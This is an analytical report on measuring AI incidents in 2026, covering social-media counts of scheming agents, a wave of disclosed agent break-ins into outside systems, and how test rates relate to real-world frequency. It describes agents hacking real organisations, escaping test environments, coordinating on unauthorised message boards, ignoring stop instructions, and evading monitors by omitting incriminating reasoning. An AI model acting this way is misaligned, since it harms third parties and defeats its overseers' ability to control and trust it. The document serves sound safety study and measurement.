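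Totals matter especially for irreversible harms. Suppose that AI agents complete one million tasks in a year, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. The next year, the risk per task falls to a quarter of what it was, but the agents complete 20 million tasks, so the chance of at least one disaster rises to 39%. Someone who looked only at the risk per task would think the danger had fallen.

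The case for using the rate is that the benefits of AI also grow with use. If three times as many people get useful help from a chatbot and the number of bad responses rises by two thirds, it would be odd to call the chatbot worse. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the net effect is what matters for policy, so any harm the AI system prevented should be subtracted from the harm it caused. For example, if robotaxis have half as many collisions per mile as human drivers, every robotaxi mile that replaces a human-driven one reduces total collisions, even as robotaxi collisions go up.

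The net effect of chatbots on self-harm depends on whether users would otherwise have called a helpline, talked to a friend or talked to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates don't account for this, so they can't show whether chatbots have increased or reduced self-harm overall. The rate per conversation is still the better guide to whether developers' safeguards are improving, while the total better reflects how urgently they need to improve.

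### Counting misbehaving agents on social media

News stories are a poor source for minor AI failures, such as those that only annoy a programmer. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for such cases on X, where users post screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first results.

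"Scheming" here means that an AI system covertly pursues a goal its developer or user doesn't want. The study also counts behaviour that is only covert or only contrary to instructions. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

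Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned AI together with a sign of scheming or shock, and that included an image or a link to a chat. From October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging duplicates and excluding experiments left 698 incidents.

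The number of incidents found rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. The study compared this with two other series to check whether people were simply talking more about AI. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

The 1.7-fold series controls for attention. If twice as many people on X had complained about scheming AI, or if X's search tool had started returning twice as many posts, both series should have doubled. Dividing the larger increase by the smaller leaves a factor of about 2.9, which more discussion of scheming cannot easily explain. This is much better than a raw count, and few incident databases have a comparable control.

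The control does not account for growth in the use of agents. Someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes can complain about AI on X, but that chatbot can't delete their files. Several companies released more capable agents during the study, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025. If the number of tasks people gave to agents also grew 2.9-fold, the agents could have misbehaved at the same rate throughout. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that to measure how prone the models are to scheme, they would need the total number of interactions, which they can't get with their method.

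The control also doesn't adjust for a change in who was posting. In the first month 0.21% of the screened posts led to an incident, and in the last month 0.60% did. A rise in the share of posts by software developers could explain this, because developers can show exactly what an agent did. For example, if 2.3% of developers' posts and 0.1% of other people's contained good evidence, a rise in developers' share from 5% to 23% would be enough to produce the increase. These last four percentages are invented, but developers did post most of the cases that the Observatory recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

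People may also have learned to post better evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. A user who sees other people's screenshots go viral might include the whole exchange next time, which could raise a report's score from 4 to 5 without any change in the agent. The scoring seems reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two human reviewers.

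The control could also overcorrect. People discuss real incidents, so an actual increase in scheming would raise the number of posts about it. Dividing by those posts would remove part of that increase from the result.

A better control would be posts in which developers show agents making ordinary mistakes, such as breaking a program or misreading a request. The number of these posts should depend on agent use and developers' willingness to share screenshots in much the same way as the number of scheming reports does. If both rose fivefold, more use or more sharing would be the natural explanation. If scheming reports rose fivefold and ordinary mistakes only doubled, that would be much stronger evidence that agents' behaviour had changed, though better agents might also make fewer ordinary mistakes.

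The study's statistical tests confirm that the difference between 65 and 319 incidents is far too large to be chance. But the tests compare daily counts, so they cannot separate worse behaviour from more use or more reporting. The study is strong evidence that such incidents happen outside laboratories and that conventional databases miss nearly all of them. It is moderate evidence that the number of incidents rose. It is weak evidence that an agent became more likely to scheme on any given task, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues are careful not to claim otherwise.

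### Was July 2026 a record?

In August 2026 the Observatory reported 306 incidents for July, up from 158 in June but fewer than the 319 that the study had found in its last "month". Headlines presented the July figure as a new high. *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, published by the Russian outlet The Insider, called it the maximum for the year.

The explanation lies mostly in the dates. The study's last month ran from February 9 to March 12, which is 32 days. A summary of the Observatory's report by a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), shows that the record belonged to a different period, the 30 days ending on August 7. There were 338 incidents in that period, or 11.3 a day, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. July itself averaged 9.9:

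| Period | Incidents a day | July 2026 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 2.0 | 4.9 times as high |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 10.0 | 1% lower |
| March 2026 peak | 10.5 | 6% lower |
| June 2026 | 5.3 | 87% higher |

The count rose fivefold between October and early March, fell by about half, and then recovered. July's count was therefore nearly double June's but no higher than March's.

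The jump from June to July is too large to attribute to chance, even if incidents tend to come in groups of four. But the new record of 338 incidents in 30 days, reached in August, is compatible with a return to the March level. If the March rate of 10.5 a day had continued, a given 30-day period would have had about a 10% chance of containing at least that many incidents. The Observatory also has many opportunities to find a high count, because it can start a 30-day period on any date.

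A change of method might account for some of the rise since June. The original study used only posts on X, and Eastern Eye describes the project as still relying on them. But The Insider reports that the analysts also counted company reports of lost control. If they added that source after March, the later counts are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Or The Insider may have described the method loosely.

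Publicity could have contributed too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, which was widely covered. Users who had read about it may have been quicker to recognise misbehaviour by their own agents and post about it. Daily incident counts from before and after the news would help to test this, especially alongside the number of posts that passed the first screening, which the original study used as its control series. If those posts had also doubled, a 94% rise in incidents would be much weaker evidence that agents were failing more often.

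Accounts of the yearly total also differ. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026. IT之家 gives 1,664 for 2026 in its headline, but its text describes this as the number identified by August 9, which could include cases from 2025. Depending on which is right, incidents averaged roughly five to eight a day from mid-March to the end of May. Either way, the spring was quieter than the March peak, so incidents did not follow a straight line from October to August.

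The OECD monitor then turned news coverage of the July figure into a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. According to an AI-generated explanation in the entry, it qualifies as an incident because the harms included "injury to persons via cyberattacks", although the Observatory had found that most of its cases caused no serious harm. Anyone who counts OECD entries as evidence that AI failures are increasing will therefore include news coverage of a rising incident count as another failure.

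## Was the run of AI agent break-ins disclosed in 2026 as unusual as it looked?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and the models broke in to look for the test answers. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had disclosed several other break-ins. To anyone following the news, AI agents seemed to have suddenly started attacking outside systems that summer.

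The table lists cases in which an agent got into an outside system without permission, or made a serious attempt.

| Case | Event date | Disclosure date | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) | Hugging Face noticed the intruder |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | April to July | July 30 | Look-back search |
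| Anthropic and OpenAI models in a UK government test | July 26 | August 4 | Security monitoring |
| OpenAI models in a vendor's test | July | August 4 | The vendor told OpenAI |
| Meta | By early August | August 5 | Meta found it |
| Anthropic model, a fourth incident | January | September | Wider look-back search |
| OpenAI agents, Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | September 24 | OpenAI told the agency after 84 days |
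| Google models, three companies | May | September | Google confirmed an outside report |

### Two ways to date the same cases

If we count Google's three companies and Anthropic's four incidents separately, there are twelve cases. None was disclosed in the first half of the year, four were disclosed in July, three in August and five in September. If twelve disclosures fell at random between January and the end of September, the chance that all would come after July 15 is about 1 in 4 million.

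At least one of the twelve cases happened in January, one in April, three in May, one in June and three in July. The other three, Meta's case and two of Anthropic's, have only approximate dates. At least seven of the twelve had already happened when Hugging Face made its announcement, although the public knew of none.

Whether July stands out depends on three cases with only approximate dates. Without them, July had three of the twelve cases. If twelve cases fall at random over seven months, the chance of three or more in the last month is about 24%. If the three approximately dated cases also happened in July, the month had six, and the chance of six or more is about 0.4%. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful here.

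None of the twelve happened after July, but that doesn't show that the agents had stopped breaking into systems. The Medicare break-in took 98 days to become public, and with the same delay, a case from late August would become public in early December. Agents also had fewer chances to break in, because Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and OpenAI later paused some of its work.

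Incident databases date their entries differently. The AI Incident Database files the UK case under July 26, the day it happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, although it describes events from April to July that Anthropic disclosed on July 30. An analyst who sorts OECD entries by date would put those break-ins in September.

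### One discovery, many searches

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company learned of its own role after a security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19 and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's disclosure then gave other companies a reason to search their logs.

Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it had identified all three incidents by the next day, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. On the day of the disclosure, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that this was becoming "something of a pattern" and that OpenAI's accident had inspired Anthropic to check. Anthropic's decision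 to check partly explains the pattern.

More searches followed. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which relays a Reuters report, says that OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face case found other agents that had escaped containment. In August, Anthropic was assembling logs for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set that its first search had missed. Those logs contained the January incident.

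Outside researchers searched too. Fortune (2026) reported that a group called the Nightingale collective had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board for about two months. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* describes six sets of investigators who found more than ten other websites that the agents had used to communicate.

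The delay before disclosure depended heavily on how a case was discovered. Hugging Face detected the intruder while it was still active and told the public within five days of the break-in. The UK AI Security Institute's monitoring caught the July 26 case within two days, as OpenAI confirms, and the institute published its report a week later. Cases found in old logs took months to disclose. The cluster of disclosures that summer therefore partly reflects when companies started looking for such cases.

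Some events had gone unrecorded even though people saw them. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A similar observation in August would almost certainly have prompted an investigation, so such events had become much more likely to be recorded.

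### A wider definition

Companies also began to disclose events that they would previously have kept to themselves. OpenAI said that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that isn't a conventional security breach. Mother Jones reports that on September 16 the company disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour and said it would now report misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against what people intended. Most of the later disclosures are not break-ins:

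| Case | Event date | Disclosure date | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts on a Canadian archive's website | May 28 and June 9 | By October 10 | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to a police website | July 18 | By October 10 | Anthropic's report |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | September 20 | Late September | Live monitoring |
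| Agents probe the website of the research group Epoch AI | October 20 | November 16 | Epoch AI noticed |
| Two xAI agents try to get into a company's work accounts | Five days, by late November | Late November | The company noticed |

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) covers the Canadian and police cases. The research lab Transluce found the Canadian attempts but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. In the Epoch AI case, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article relaying another outlet's report, says the company running the experiment identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The xAI agents made 31 attempts and never reached any employee data, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

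California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, gives an idea of how many cases remain undisclosed. The state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint says the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested these allegations.

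If the figures are right and describe the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of the cases. OpenAI could triple the public count by publishing the rest, even if its agents did nothing new.

### How many runs did the companies search?

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation and were counted as one incident.

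After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (logs of what a model did), including many unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched.

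The rate fell almost 3,000-fold between the two searches, although the models had not changed. BTW Media warned against turning even the first search into a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test, configuration and date. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, had internet access by mistake and had been told it had none. A developer could then estimate separately how often containment fails and how its models behave when it does.

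OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable totals. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "petabytes of agent activity logs", but their size does not show how many runs they contain or how many of those anyone has checked.

Several of the cases also have a common cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one vendor, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that cases at OpenAI and Meta involved the same vendor. If so, six of the twelve cases came from one company's tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", and the shared vendor strengthens that point. But a misconfigured test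 explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they attacked real organisations.

### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article from September 26, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources counted cases in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", ranging from setting up message boards to hijacking websites. The total included failed attempts, and most incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

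It also mixed incidents from the real world with incidents from tests where the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. A combined total can't show how often an ordinary user's agent misbehaves.

The published figures for 2026 differ mainly because they count different things:

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Break-ins and serious attempts in the first table | 12 |
| OpenAI's publicly reported losses of control by mid-November | 27 |
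| OpenAI's admitted losses of control, according to California | More than 80 |
| Problematic steps by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Tens of thousands |

Counts can differ even for a single test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) gives 17, and the first table counts the whole episode as one case. If every edit to the German wiki counted as an incident, that wiki would account for more than 15,000 incidents.

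Mills explains that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of misbehaviour can produce tens of thousands of incidents. If there were 481 million runs, 20,000 incidents would be one in 24,000, but if there were 300,000, it would be one in 15, or 6.7%, which is not very small.

The article also reports that one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape its test environment 1.5% of the time. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 incidents, and reaching 20,000 would take about 1.3 million runs. Even 4,500 is a high estimate, because the 1.5% came from tests that a model could pass only by escaping.

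Mills's sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands, and it probably would as investigators read more logs. That growth would be evidence of how large the backlog was, but not of whether agents were getting worse.

### One-off or general problem?

Some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, according to Mills. They expected later incidents to be less severe because controls had improved and the tests, which used an unreleased model, had been unusual. Meta's spokesperson similarly described unprompted behaviour by its Muse agent in November as "isolated incidents".

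OpenAI (2026) took a different position in its official July 21 announcement, calling the intrusion "unprecedented" but also saying that it expected such incidents to become more common as models with hacking skills spread. In August it called the case a "warning shot". An unprecedented event can be the first of many, and whether it counts as the first depends on how narrowly one describes it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued in August that the known cases had three conditions in common: developers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. It asked whether the cluster was a coincidence or a sign that models at different companies had crossed the same capability threshold. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Mills that they had limited confidence that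 companies could prevent all such behaviour.

Some of these statements also served the speakers' interests. A company that has just caused a serious incident benefits if people think it was exceptional, but it can also defend itself by describing the problem as general. After California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

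If the incidents came only from one unusual test, other companies should find little in their logs, and incidents should stop once OpenAI fixes that test. The evidence so far points against this. Anthropic, Google and Meta all found cases of their own, and OpenAI had another escape on September 20, after it had tightened security. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

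The severity of the incidents fits the one-off reading better. Altman said in late September that the Hugging Face intrusion was the worst OpenAI had seen. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse than its four known incidents, each of which involved one model working alone. The evidence so far suggests that agents at several companies cross boundaries, but that an intrusion as large as the one at Hugging Face is still exceptional. If severity has a heavy tail, though, the same general problem could produce many minor incidents and an occasional enormous one.

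### What better searching cannot explain

The scale of coordination among agents at OpenAI is hard to attribute to selection effects. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13. Some looked for weaknesses, while others searched for passwords or coordinated the work.

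People would probably have noticed an earlier swarm of that size, so the lack of an older example suggests there wasn't one. Agent activity had caused an outage at OpenAI on July 4, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the intrusion. But agents also made thousands of edits to the German wiki, and the public did not find out until September, which weakens this argument. OpenAI's timeline also dates the first message on its internal board to May 12, so the coordination was at least two months old when it led to the Hugging Face break-in. It could have been large for some time before anyone understood it.

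Cases in which different models faced the same obstacle are better evidence of a change. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI said that earlier models had encountered the weakness in its test environment and given up. The later models got through. A new hole in the environment cannot explain the difference, because the weakness was already there. Nor can a look-back search, because searching past records does not change what a model can do. However, the later models may have had more time or more attempts. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally high reasoning effort had driven the incident.

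The choice of tasks also mattered. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one the models had solved before. Break-ins could become more common without any change in the models if developers set more nearly impossible tasks and let agents work on them longer. In the October experiment involving Epoch AI, the task was impossible by design and the agents were told never to give up.

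OpenAI also ran its newest monitoring tools over old logs from a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Rates of unauthorised communication and of probing the test environment rose as training progressed. The same tools covered the whole run, so improved detection cannot explain the rise. But OpenAI examined this single run because of what happened later, and had tuned the tools to recognise the behaviour seen in July. The rise is therefore weak evidence about whether agents in general became worse during 2026.

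Anthropic's tests do not support the idea that each new model is more reckless than the last. When the company recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, models can behave differently in simulations than in real use.

### The comparison that would decide it

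To find out whether break-ins became more common, an investigator could apply the same search method to equal samples of logs from earlier and later months. The samples would need the same mix of tasks, similar internet access and similar limits on how long agents could work. The investigator should define an incident in advance and hide the dates and model names from whoever reviews the flagged cases. Comparing several models within each month would help separate a change in the models from a change in how companies test them.

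Serious incidents are so rare that detecting a change in their rate would require large samples. Anthropic's first search found about 4.3 affected runs per 100,000. Starting from that rate, an investigator would need about 540,000 runs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate had doubled, the expected number of affected runs would be about 23 in the earlier sample and 46 in the later one. The samples would need to be larger still if incidents come in groups, as four of Anthropic's six affected runs did. Failed attempts are probably more common, so counting them too would reduce the number of runs needed.

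The search method must also be equally good at finding old and new incidents. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents it already knew about. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a method that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as a simulation. If newer models are more persuasive, such monitors could miss more of their incidents and make those models look safer.

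No company or outside investigator appears to have published this comparison by late November 2026. Anthropic's search comes closest, but its published summary combines all months and models. METR (2026) says that OpenAI limited the independent investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded earlier incidents from training. Anthropic has since promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents, which could make the comparison possible for at least one company.

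## What can a safety test or a striking transcript say about frequency?

AI agents break into outside systems so rarely that investigators may have to search hundreds of thousands of logs to find a few cases. Safety testers save time by creating situations in which misbehaviour is likely. For example, they might give an agent a task with no permitted solution and see whether it breaks the rules. A test like this can produce dozens of cases in a week, but its failure rate applies only to the situation the testers created.

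To get from there to the rate in ordinary use, one also needs to know how often that situation comes up:

**rate in ordinary use = share of uses in which the scenario arises × rate within the scenario**

Statisticians call the rate within a scenario a conditional rate, and the rate across all uses an unconditional rate. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 30% of test runs. If one real task in 100 resembles the test, a million tasks will include about 3,000 violations. If one in a million does, three million tasks will include about one. When several scenarios can lead to the same behaviour, their contributions to the unconditional rate add up.

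Testers measure the rate of violations within the scenario, but usually nobody has measured how often the scenario arises. That frequency can also change. If users start giving agents hopeless tasks ten times as often, violations will become ten times as common, but the test result will still be 30%.

A model's rate of misbehaviour can be far higher in a safety test than in actual use. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its break-ins, Claude Opus 5 did severe harm about 30% of the time. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. It put the frequency of these attempts below 0.01%. If both figures described the same behaviour, fewer than one internal use in 3,000 could have resembled the simulation. The behaviours are not quite the same, and monitors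 miss some cases, so this is only a rough indication.

### How tests select for failure

Developers often build tests from past failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company built some of its conversation tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent average use.

This method also biases comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of prompts, with no tendency to fail on the same ones. If a tester collects the prompts that the old model failed on and gives them to both models, the old model will fail on all of them and the new model on 5%. In practice the bias is smaller, because models share weaknesses and don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety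 training. It expected older models to do worse because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them.

Testers can also exaggerate a rate by trying many scenarios and publishing only the most alarming result. Suppose they try 200 scenarios, running each one 20 times, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 1% in every scenario. There is a 97% chance that at least one scenario will show a rate of 10% or more by luck, so the published rate will probably be at least ten times too high. Testers can avoid this by running the chosen scenario again and reporting only the new runs.

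A published transcript usually doesn't show how many others the testers read. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, then 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of at least one example. That example could look exactly like one from a model that misbehaves every time.

Counting tests instead of runs also hides how many runs were searched. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. This result can occur even if cheating is rare. If models cheat in 1% of runs, an evaluation with 500 runs has a 99% chance of containing at least one case.

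### Three results from 2026

The 1.5% rate of escape attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 came from tests that the model could pass only by escaping, because the testers had in effect removed the legitimate solution. The denominator therefore includes only runs with no permitted way to succeed, and probably only a tiny share of ordinary tasks are like that.

The sound comparison is with another model's rate on the same tests, with the same time limit. The number of runs also matters. If the 1.5% came from three attempts in 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.5% to 4.3%, so a model that scored 3% might be no worse. With 150 attempts in 10,000 runs, the interval would be 1.3% to 1.8%.

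The second result comes from the UK government test in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. But that percentage combines seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
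| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The headline rate would have been about 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and about 1.3% if it had left Mythos 5 out.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and deliberately left internet access on. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as off limits but did not explain how agents could use the internet. The 8.2% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

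Comparing Mythos 5 with Sol is more reasonable, because both faced the same task. If the runs were independent, a gap this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not all independent. If Mythos 5's nine runs amounted to three independent cases, that chance would be about 39%. The test gives some reason to suspect that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour, but the true difference could be much smaller than the one observed.

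The third result, from September, concerns simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of its runs in AISI's test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the filters. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the simulation had no internet access, and Astra started with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

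If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If the two models were equally likely to attack, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 0.3% of the time. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Astra is more likely than Sol to attack in this simulation.

The 29.2% rate also depends on details of the scenario. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, and Astra might then have stopped. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that models may notice they are in a simulation.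 This could lower the rate if models are more careful when they suspect a test, or raise it if they are less careful because they think nobody can get hurt.

### Which model is safer?

Other tests rank the two OpenAI models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

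These results are compatible because each rate applies only to the scenario tested. Suppose AISI's simulation and OpenAI's test represented the only two situations in which either model oversteps. Astra's rate is 22.9 percentage points higher in the first, and Sol's is 48 points higher in the second. Astra would then overstep more often overall only if the first situation arose more than about 2.1 times as often as the second (48 / 22.9). Even if Astra overstepped less often, it could be the more dangerous model if its violations were more harmful.

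With a sample of ordinary tasks, researchers don't have to guess how common each scenario is. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is better evidence about everyday coding at OpenAI than either attack test, though it may not apply to other users.

The comparison assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching both models. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two misbehaved equally often. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. Checking a random sample of unflagged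 runs would help show whether the monitor misses more of Astra's violations.

### Can a single case be enough?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory. It recommends that researchers studying scheming avoid the same mistakes.

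In an anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing about the water and then about the bird. To tell which, one would need to know how often she produced pairs of signs that made no sense. Similarly, if a model lies in a transcript after learning that its developer plans to replace it, one should ask how many transcripts the researchers read. The researchers also need a control condition to check whether the model lies just as often when nobody plans to replace it.

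Summerfield and colleagues worked at AISI, which a year later argued for taking a few events seriously. AISI said the behaviour in its July test was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention." One case was enough to show that the behaviour could happen. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it did not need a failure rate to see that such access was no longer safe.

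Waiting for a reliable rate can also allow more harm. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in a million uses, it takes ten million uses on average to produce ten cases, and a rate based on ten cases is still uncertain by about 30%. If a precaution is easy, such as cutting off unnecessary internet access, it makes sense to take it after the first case.

This argument is more reliable for establishing what an agent did than why it did it. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

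Anthropic then added the control conditions that an anecdote lacks by restarting its models from various points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

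They also showed that one of the original transcripts made an internal research model look much safer than it was. In that transcript, the model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs.

### What zero cases show

If a behaviour has probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives approximately

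p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. A test with no cases in 10,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 cases in a billion similar uses. The true number could also be zero. To bring the limit down to one case in a billion uses, a developer would need three billion clean runs.

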